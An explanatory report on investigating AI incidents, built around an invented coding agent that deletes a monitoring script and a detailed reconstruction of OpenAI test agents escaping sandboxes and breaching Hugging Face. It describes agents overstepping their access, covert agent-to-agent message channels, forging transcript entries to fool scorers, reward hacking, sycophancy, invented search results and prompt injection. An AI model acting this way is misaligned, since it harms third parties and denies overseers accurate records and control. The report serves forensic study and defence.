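# Investigating unexpected AI behaviour: explaining the cause, tracing the affected systems and predicting recurrence

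## What must an investigation of an AI incident establish?

An investigation of an AI incident tries to explain what an AI system did, what it affected, why it acted and whether it will act that way again. Researchers call this work AI forensics. It draws on computer forensics, accident inquiries in industries such as aviation, and research into how language models behave. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reserves the name for cases where the AI system is the object of the inquiry, because other writers use it for AI tools that help with ordinary computer investigations. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke a limit that people had set for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a narrower definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic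 organisation. That definition requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard.

In an invented case, a company asks an AI coding agent to make a slow program run faster. By morning the program is faster, but an engineer notices that a script is missing from the program's folder. The script sent the security team a copy of every command the agent ran, and nobody had told the agent to touch it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this kind of inquiry, starts from much the same situation. So does *Why did my model do that*, in which a coding agent puts a bug into the code that monitors it.

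The engineer first has to establish what the agent did. If a script is missing, for example, the agent may have deleted it with a direct command, or it may have run a clean-up tool that deleted it along with fifty other files. The engineer also has to find out which systems were affected. If the agent held a password to the company's code store, this includes which other machines it entered and what it did there when nobody was recording its commands. The investigation should then establish whether anyone lost data or money as a result, and why the agent acted as it did. Managers will also need to know whether the behaviour is likely to recur, because they have to decide whether to switch the agent back on the next day.

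Regulators already ask for much of this. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, a serious-incident report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the provider's response and a root cause analysis. The cause is usually the hardest of these to establish, and the forecast of recurrence depends on it.

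### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On each turn, the surrounding software (the scaffolding) gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn.

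A transcript is the stored record of one such run, with the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer's disk. They found that the transcripts were the richest single source of evidence. In the invented case, a transcript might show the agent timing the program, finding that the script added a delay to every command, and deleting the script.

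Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to files and the network. Confinement can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

Incident reports also repeatedly use the term "reward hacking". During training, and in many tests, a program scores the model's work, and the model may reward hack by getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, the small checks programmers use to confirm that code works. If the company in the invented case scored its agent on speed alone, deleting the script would be a simple reward hack.

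### What "we never trained it to do that" can mean

Training can teach a model to behave in ways its developer never wanted. After an incident, a developer may well say that it never trained the model to behave this way, but this may be true only of what the developer intended.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its chat models, that unintentionally made the model flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI hypothesised that several changes, including one meant to make better use of user feedback, had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the flattery. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this kind of feedback can reward flattery even if no one intends it to. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a harmful behaviour that no one had deliberately introduced, which emerged while OLMo 2, a family of language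 models, was learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In other cases, training rewarded the habits that produced an action but never the action itself. When Anthropic's testers planted fake defamatory material about the company in the search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5, the model gave its user invented search results instead. Anthropic's follow-up, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises, found that the model, though it appeared to be deceiving its user, had taken the material for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a page or email hoping the model will obey it. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore such text. It presumably hadn't trained the model to make up search results, but a model that must both report results and ignore them may end up inventing some.

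The coding agent's deletion could have had either of two causes. Its training may have rewarded faster programs without taking account of what was deleted. Or it may have learned to find the slowest step on some tasks and to remove unused files on others, then combined the two for the first time that night. In the first case, the developer would have to correct a scoring rule. In the second, there may be no faulty rule, and the developer would have to train the model on a situation its earlier training left out.

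### Mistake or misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes two ways an AI system can cause harm without an ill-intentioned user. A mistake is harm that the system did not realise it was causing. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance, causing a blackout. Misalignment is harm that the system causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. Researchers in model forensics, the study of why a model took a concerning action, have adopted the distinction and also apply it to the user's intent.

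Whether an incident counts as misalignment depends mostly on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues read broadly. They include models that have an instinctive bias, models whose training has convinced them that some harmful action is good, and models that make no attempt to hide what they do. Misalignment therefore covers much more than deception. They also warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover every case.

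For the coding agent, the two diagnoses call for different repairs. If it mistook the script for leftover test code, a simple filter will probably be enough. The filter scans each command for destructive patterns and holds any match until a person approves it. Shah and colleagues add other remedies for mistakes, such as more capable models, gradual deployment and keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes. If the agent instead knew what the script was for and wanted to be rid of it, it has a reason to look for wording that the filter misses. The company then has to treat it as an untrusted insider, with tight limits on its access and independent monitoring of its work, and must investigate what else it did while the script was gone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its tests of frontier models: a model that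 misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and goes ahead.

An investigation must distinguish subversion from confusion, because mistaking either for the other does harm. A company that mistakes subversion for confusion may install a filter and wrongly feel safe. The opposite mistake may lead it to cripple a useful tool, and people will find the next alarm harder to believe.

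The company cannot tell from the deletion alone whether the model was confused or had ill intent, because either can produce the same action. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on methods for such cases, starts from this problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten episodes in which alarming behaviour turned out to have an explanation its writers call benign. They chose the ten to make that point, so the list doesn't show how often alarms are false.

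"Benign" is also a broad category. One of the ten concerns Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, which completed tasks by aggressive methods that the user would not have endorsed. Anthropic attributed this to overzealousness about the user's goal. But an overzealous agent may know that it is crossing a line. If the coding agent recognised the security team's script and deleted it anyway because its instructions were to make the program fast, it would be misaligned on the definition by Shah and colleagues, even if it had no objection to oversight. The filter might not contain such an agent either, if the agent treats it as one more thing that slows the program down. An investigation therefore has to establish separately what the model knew and what it was pursuing.

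### Three layers of causes

Whether the model knew is a question about one moment. Accident investigators also examine what led up to that moment. Ezell and colleagues borrow the investigators' idea of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's decisions down to a single slip. Their framework has three layers.

System factors are properties that an agent carries from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to direct it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

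Contextual factors are specific to a particular task: how the user worded it, which tools the agent had, and what information the agent encountered. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made changes nobody had asked for and left the computer unusable. They list broader access than a task needs as a contextual factor.

Cognitive errors are the visible failures closest to the harm, and the framework sorts them by the step that went wrong. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the steps with an assistant that adds payments to a website. It may overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand what a subscription is (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). They stress that the labels describe behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

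Applied to the deleted script, the framework yields a list of hypotheses, each with records that could test it.

| Layer | Possible cause | Records that test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training rewarded speed and ignored side effects; the system prompt named no protected files | Training documentation, change logs, system prompt, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | The user asked for "anything slow" to go; the agent had deletion rights it did not need; an old note described the script as obsolete | User prompts, files and pages the agent read, tool permissions, tool errors |
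| Cognitive errors | The agent missed the line naming the security team, took the script for test code, or ranked speed above oversight | Chain of thought, the agent's responses and tool calls, timestamps |

Several rows can apply to the same incident, because its causes form a chain. Some causes also fit more than one row. A badly chosen reward, for example, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a cause in the row that best suggests a fix. They concede that their list is incomplete and that the science behind the cognitive layer is young.

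Ezell and colleagues' worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The published accounts indicate that the scaffolding failed to filter the email (system) and that Copilot had access to an inbox containing it (context). They leave open whether, at the cognitive layer, Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or recognised them and complied. The framework counts both as cognitive errors, although only the first is clearly a mistake. The three layers therefore help investigators find causes but do not by themselves separate mistake from misalignment. To do that, investigators would need at least the model's reasoning, which Microsoft's public advisories did not include.

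### Why a complete log is not enough

Investigators cannot rely on reproducing an agent's behaviour by restoring the machine and repeating the task, although this mostly works for conventional software. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of standing notes instead. Its behaviour varied between runs even though they held fixed everything they could control.

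Gruber and Hilgert name three sources of the variation. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different tools. The scaffolding assembles the model's input afresh each time, from memory files and workspace contents that keep changing. Outside services also return different results at different times. Configuration files, stored passwords and folder layouts were the same on every run, so they remain ordinary evidence. But an investigator who checks only the scheduled jobs will miss half the reminders. And if the coding agent leaves the script alone when the engineer reruns the task once, that doesn't rule the agent out, because it may delete the script only one time in five.

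The original agent may also no longer exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the inquiry. A company that rents the model has no copy of its own to examine, whereas a computer examiner can keep a copy of a disk and return to it years later.

Even a perfect replay would only show the deletion again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* puts the underlying difficulty in three words, "behavior underdetermines motivation", and a little probability shows how much this matters. Write $a$ for the action, $K$ for the hypothesis that the agent knew it was violating its instructions, and $C$ for the hypothesis that it was confused. Bayes' rule gives

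$$\frac{P(K \mid a)}{P(C \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid K)}{P(a \mid C)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(C)}.$$

An agent's action shifts the odds between two explanations only to the extent that one predicts it better than the other. Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 99 that a violation was knowing rather than confused, and think a knowing agent would delete the script in 80% of runs and a confused one in 40%. The deletion doubles the odds to 2 to 99, which is still a probability of about 2%. Suppose they then discover that the agent also forged log entries to make the script appear to be running, and judge that a knowing agent would do this in 50% of runs and a confused one in 1%. The odds rise fifty-fold, to roughly even. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain, but the example shows why investigators look for actions that are likely under only one of the explanations.

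The chain of thought is often the best source of hypotheses about why a model acted as it did, since it may contain the model's reason. But providers increasingly release only summaries of it, and even the full text does not always include what influenced the model.

There may also be no single reason for what a model did. A model may represent a belief at one point in its text but not at another, or one part of its network may drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits this concern to Jack Lindsey and responds by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Under that definition, the claim that the coding agent "wanted speed" implies a prediction about how it would act with other folders and scripts, which investigators can check.

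## How is the sequence of events rebuilt from the records?

To judge why an agent acted, investigators need to know the order of events. The agent that deleted the script can only have known it was removing a security tool if it read the line naming the security team before it deleted the file. If it read that line an hour later, the deletion looks much more like a mistake.

### What each record can prove

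Gruber and Hilgert ran experiments to find where an agent leaves such evidence. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and copied its whole disk before and after each action, from the installation to individual requests. They compared consecutive copies to list the files that each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They then filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the contents of the remaining files against what they had typed. Almost everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, so an investigator with this list can go straight to the relevant files on another computer.

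They sort these traces into five groups, which they call planes: context, configuration, execution, model interaction and scheduling. They checked whether the groups were complete by comparing them with published lists of traces from two related AI systems. An agent's own folder covers only part of an incident. Once the agent contacts other machines, investigators also need the network and login records that other systems keep.

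| Record | What investigators can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent read and reasoned, which tool calls it made and what came back | Whether the entries are complete and true |
| Configuration file and its older backups | Which model, message channels and permissions the agent had, and how these changed | Whether the agent used a permission |
| Memory files | What the agent carried over from earlier conversations | What the file contained at the time, if the agent has since rewritten it |
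| Scheduled jobs and their run logs | Which actions started without a new message from the user | Who wanted the job in the first place |
| Disk snapshots | Which files changed between two points in time | Why they changed |
| Network and login records | Which outside address a machine contacted, when, and with whose credentials | Which agent did it, if several share a login |
| Model version | Which model to examine or rerun | Whether the provider altered the model without renaming it |

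Investigators also have to decide how far each action came from the user. For Gruber and Hilgert, the central question in such cases is how what the agent did compares with what the user requested, knew about or intended. The agent may delete a file because the user typed "delete this file", or it may start something that nobody asked for. Many disputed actions probably fall between these extremes, as when a user asks for a tidy inbox and the agent closes an account to stop the newsletters. The transcript shows the last user message before the action, and the list of scheduled jobs shows whether the agent was following a standing instruction, which it may have written for itself.

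### What an investigator can reach

Few investigators hold all of these records, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their process model by the investigator's level of access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves), its training data and the software that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployed system's logs, prompts, tool calls and configuration, but not the weights or training data. A company that rents a model usually has this level of access. An investigator with black-box access sees only what goes into the system, what comes out and what it visibly does. Regulators who arrive after the event typically have only black-box access.

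In one invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant looks up, an injected instruction, a model update or weak checks on the transaction tool. The firm can compare its logs with the stored documents and may find a corrupted entry. It cannot test the training data, which only the model's provider holds. The regulator has to probe the assistant from outside or build a stand-in model, so its conclusions deserve less confidence than the firm's or the provider's.

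For each kind of access, the model sets out four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Investigators should first collect whatever will disappear soonest. The text the AI was processing when it acted may exist for only seconds. Logs and document stores last longer, and weights and training data longer still. But OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to a temporary folder outside its main one, so those logs may need to be collected early.

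Evidence is also harder to preserve with less access to the model. The model's owner can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A company that rents the model can freeze its configuration and copy its logs. An outsider can save the inputs, outputs and times, along with the version name the provider gives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which model version produced an output as an open problem.

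### The Hugging Face incident, April to July 2026

Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack appeared on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and includes a table of events timed to the minute. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers June 26 to July 13. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had white-box access, while METR's access was closer to grey-box because it had transcripts with the full chain of thought but could not query the main model involved. Hugging Face had its own server records and could see only what the agents did on those servers.

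METR's evidence came from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings, so the two accounts are only partly independent. The chronology relies on OpenAI's account for the precursors in May and the detection in July.

OpenAI's agents installed software in their sandboxes from Artifactory, a package store that the company hosted internally. Many of them shared one login to it, so a login record alone could not show which agent had taken an action. The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote to the store on April 20. On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive documents that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On May 12, another agent left a note in the store asking for a protein database file that it lacked. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added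 their own, and the store became a message board.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store while working on ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found the agents using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

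Late on July 4 the agents' traffic brought the store down. On July 5 responders found a user account and other changes that nobody had authorised, which suggested that an intruder had administrator rights. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt, empty store went live on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC). At about 23:00 that day, an agent whose task was impossible posted a request for help in the new store, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing there. On July 9, agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider, and later used it as a base. At 09:41 on July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. An agent first got internal data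 from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on July 11, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of them. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Most ran an unreleased OpenAI model (the internal research model), and a few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. METR suspects an outside process killed them but could not determine why. The remaining agents went further into Hugging Face's systems until the company cut them off on July 13. That same morning, agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store.

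When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI had not yet noticed its own part in it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says that it still had no evidence of a connection to Hugging Face at that point.

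On July 20, responders linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21.

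### Warnings that nobody connected

Staff at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May and again on June 27. But OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The company treated the break-in as a security flaw in one product. It blocked the vulnerable routes, reported the flaw to the store's developer and restarted the tests. Agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt store went live.

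Each warning probably seemed to have an innocent explanation when it arrived. A network scan during a test of hacking skills may not have seemed strange to the person on call, and an overloaded package store is an ordinary engineering problem. The events look alarming when listed in sequence, but nobody seems to have done that at the time. OpenAI's inquiry to Hugging Face on July 17 shows that the company was still far from connecting them, since it was asking only whether it was a victim.

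OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it doesn't describe how it tested this. An earlier page would have achieved little if the responders had made the same decision as on June 27. Under a new rule, which may matter more, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

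### Where the two accounts meet

METR's account offers a partial check on OpenAI's table for July 10 and 11. METR places the discovery of the credentials at around 09:40, the first disclosure of Hugging Face data at around 04:40 and the first command at around 16:00, all within ten minutes of OpenAI's times. However, METR reports that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI reports 14. Neither explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

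The OpenAI and METR accounts also appear to differ on when the rebuilt store became a message board. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on July 8, about seven hours before METR's date for the main board. Both times may be right, because METR found that the agent behind the main board learned to create entries in the store about seven hours before it used one to ask for help, and made some test entries in between. OpenAI may have counted one of these tests as the first message. A server can record that somebody wrote an entry at 16:01, but investigators need the agent's reasoning to tell whether it was a test or a message.

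### Choosing the transcripts

METR and Redwood started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws the agents had used. Transcripts picked this way are useful for following a break-in step by step, but they are a poor basis for describing the whole group of agents, because the search can miss agents that helped the attack without carrying out any of those steps.

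METR measured how much was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board, excluding pieces of shared files, and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents the search had missed, it estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

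For METR's last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from either model, dated July 7 to 13, that contained the board's address. This gave 1,196 transcripts, of which 1,074 came from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many were already in the earlier set, so the combined total was about 1,300. METR drew a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. It matched six more to a likely author or to a script that an author had left running, and found no match for the remaining one.

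METR concludes from this that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That may be slightly too confident, because with one miss in 100, a 95% confidence interval for the true share starts at about 94.5%. Even 94.5% would be a large improvement over 30%.

The new selection allowed METR to correct several errors. It had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appears all over the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. Once it could trace messages to their authors, it realised that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main coordinators. In the transcripts, it also found false entries that its earlier searches had missed.

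The fuller set also let METR estimate how many agents on the board had joined the attack. The first set was unsuitable for this because OpenAI had chosen it by looking for signs of the attack. In the fuller set, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined, or 58%. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, the share was over 90%. The second figure better reflects how an agent on the board responded once the attack was under way.

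Tracing which agents read which messages also helps investigators judge how far a user instructed an action or the agent initiated it. OpenAI had told each agent to use one specified flaw against one target, and that instruction did not cover Hugging Face. But agents on the board gave each other assignments, and METR thinks some may have taken these for instructions. An investigator who saw only one agent's prompt and actions could easily miss this.

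Even the larger set that METR studied includes only agents that had been in contact with the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR's figures therefore cannot show how many agents cheated on their own, or how an agent that never found the board would have behaved.

### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for the individual actions. Some agents ran for days, so METR could not have compared their actions without finer timing. It looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date or receiving a fresh reply from a website. It then spread the steps in between evenly. If step $a$ happened at time $t_a$ and step $b$ at time $t_b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

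$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

Suppose an agent saw the clock at 10:00 on step 40 and at 10:10 on step 60. The formula puts step 50 at 10:05. But if step 41 was a command that took nine minutes, step 50 happened at about 10:09.

To see how much such errors matter, METR removed known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters and a removed one usually has a close neighbour. METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were accurate to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments.

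Twenty actions are enough to show that the method works in general, but not to rule out large errors in sparse stretches. The reconstructed times are precise enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face over a few hours on July 11, but too coarse to settle which of two agents had an idea first if they had it minutes apart. METR ran into this problem when one case of tampering appeared to predate the message board. It concluded that the time, the order of the transcript or the label was probably wrong.

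### Gaps and false entries

Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the containers (the isolated environments in which the agents ran) sometimes reset. A reset removed the latest stretch of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but messages on the board stayed there. Two of the 100 messages in METR's sample came from such a lost stretch. The same agent sent both, and later noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

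Three other messages in the sample were dated after their likely author's transcript ended, one of them by three and a half hours, so OpenAI's copy of these transcripts may have been cut short. METR separately estimates that resets erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Overall, it thinks it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

False entries are a more serious problem, because a reader has no reason to check them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found tool calls whose recorded command or result did not match what had happened. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. All the false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise.

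The true share is probably higher, since METR knows of cases that its AI classifier missed. METR doubts that the agents managed anything much more ambitious. Going from crude experiments to a falsification that hides itself is a big step, and METR would expect to have seen attempts in between. This argument is sensible, but it relies on the same searches that missed some of the crude cases.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither organisation says whether they do.

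### Which records to rely on

How far investigators can trust a record depends largely on whether the agent could write to it. They need the agent's transcript because no other record contains the agent's reasoning. But the transcript is weaker evidence of what a command did, so investigators should check important commands against a record the agent couldn't write to, such as the receiving server's log. They should be even more cautious with memory files and notes that the agent can rewrite.

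The board's contents are an intermediate case. They revealed gaps in the transcripts because they were stored in a different system from the one that reset. But OpenAI copied them on July 20, a week after agents had regained administrator rights over that system. METR found agents that tried to change or delete messages, but none that succeeded. It thinks significant alteration is unlikely but cannot exclude it, and it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. Hourly copies to storage that the agents could not reach would have shown whether messages had been altered.

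Records held by different organisations are the hardest for an agent to falsify together. The best example in this case is the link between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. Leaked credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because anyone might have found them. But the two companies had also separately identified the same storage account, and Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's package store. An agent that had altered every transcript at OpenAI would still have left those traces at Hugging Face.

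Copies also have to be independent from an early stage. A hash can show that a transcript has not changed since it was hashed, but it would not detect a false entry that an agent made while the transcript was being written.

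## How is communication between agents traced?

Suppose the coding agent that deleted the security team's script had first opened a shared folder and read a note in which another agent called the script obsolete. The transcript would contain the note, but it might not show who wrote it, who else read it, or whether the agent would have deleted the script anyway. To find out, investigators have to identify the agents' communication channels, collect the messages, match each one to its writer and readers, and test whether it changed what a reader did.

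### Sanctioned and improvised channels

OpenAI trains its models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model launch a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. The developer of such a tool can make it label every message with its sender, recipient and time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for methods that find the agent responsible for a failure, collects its records with a program that sits between the agents and the language model. The program forwards each request to the model and logs it with the response. Pattern matching then extracts the agents' names, which many systems put in the message headers.

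Even these logs can be hard to use. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that agents' records have no common format, and that few formats cover messages between agents together with reasoning, tool calls, memory and changes to outside systems. Logs may also record an exchange but not which information one agent took from another. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) therefore proposes making text traceable to its author as the model generates it. A developer would have to set this up before anything went wrong.

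When agents improvise a channel, investigators first have to recognise it as one. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrote most of their messages as directory names in OpenAI's package store. In a log of their tool calls, such a message would look like the ordinary creation of a directory. Agents could use some channels without permission to write files. The first board in the July test runs, active about five hours before the main one, consisted of made-up page names that agents had requested through the store, which kept a record of them.

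An agent's reasoning is often the best clue that something it wrote is a message to another agent. In *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Eastland reports on a conference talk in which OpenAI staff showed the reasoning behind the May 12 note asking for a missing file. The agent that wrote the note thought that another agent in a different environment might upload the file.

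Agents can pass information to each other unintentionally. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test how a system worked, and that agents who came across the notes inferred that other agents were present. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators therefore have to consider every place where one agent can leave something that another can find.

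The list of places where agents communicate is unlikely to be complete. METR had an AI model search all its transcripts for communication outside the main board. The search found several other channels but missed one in which agents wrote messages into the descriptive fields attached to stored files. METR found that channel only because it was also searching for attempts to delete messages. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages.

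### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

The part of the store that served as the main board held about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it. Agents began their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual listing tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. About 1.2 million entries had this prefix, and METR worked directly with only those.

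METR examined the other 18.8 million entries with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. Based on a sample, it believes over 90% came from agents cheating on hacking tasks, mostly by trying to reach web pages. The entries are still evidence of what the agents did, even if they contain no messages.

The log held about 17 times as many entries (1.2 million) as messages and files. Each entry could hold only a limited number of characters, so agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR grouped entries with matching prefixes, put the numbered pieces in order and tried to decode the result. It identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, and fully decoded 4,489 of the files. It also found about 63,000 messages that were not files. Most of the remaining entries looked like stray pieces of files, but METR thinks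 they included a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages. It puts the total at more than 70,000 messages and files, from about 1,200 agents.

METR later used the agents' transcripts to build a second dataset of the messages they had written or read. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board itself. METR attributes most of the excess to messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long. An investigator without a copy of the board could easily have overestimated the number of posted messages by half.

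### Matching messages to agents

Agents on the board chose their own names, often based on their task number. Three agents with the same task called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. METR was at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. It concluded that names were usually reliable once it had the fuller set of transcripts and could find the action that created a message.

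One exception came on July 13, when an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. The agents responded by signing some messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that the key's holder wrote the message, but only the agent's own claim connects the key to a name. Signed messages also made up less than 1% of the total, so METR needed transcripts to identify the writers of the rest.

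METR bases its claim that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity on a test with 100 random messages. But to read the reasoning around a message, an investigator needs the exact action that created it, and the test found that action for 93 of the 100 messages (95% confidence interval roughly 86% to 97%).

The test also measures coverage of messages, which can differ from coverage of agents. If one agent posted 1,000 messages on a board and 50 others posted one each, investigators could lack the transcripts of all 50 and still find that they had covered about 95% of the messages. An agent that read the board but never posted could not appear in the sample. METR probably did have the transcripts of most of these silent readers, because OpenAI had selected every transcript from the test that contained the board's address, but the sample of messages cannot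 confirm this.

The test also does not cover the files, which METR excluded from the sample, or messages on other channels. But it is good evidence that METR was not missing a large group of active writers on the main board between July 7 and 13. Missing such a group was the main worry about its earlier, much smaller set.

### Following the coordinator's assignments

About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget. The founder handed over its notes to the new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] became the board's central coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that its share fell from nearly 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11.

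These shares understate its reach because agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of the work. To trace an assignment further, investigators find the point in the recipient's transcript where it read the message, check what it then asked other agents to do, and repeat this for each of those agents. The result is part of a provenance graph, a map of which process, file, credential or machine passed information to which other, and when.

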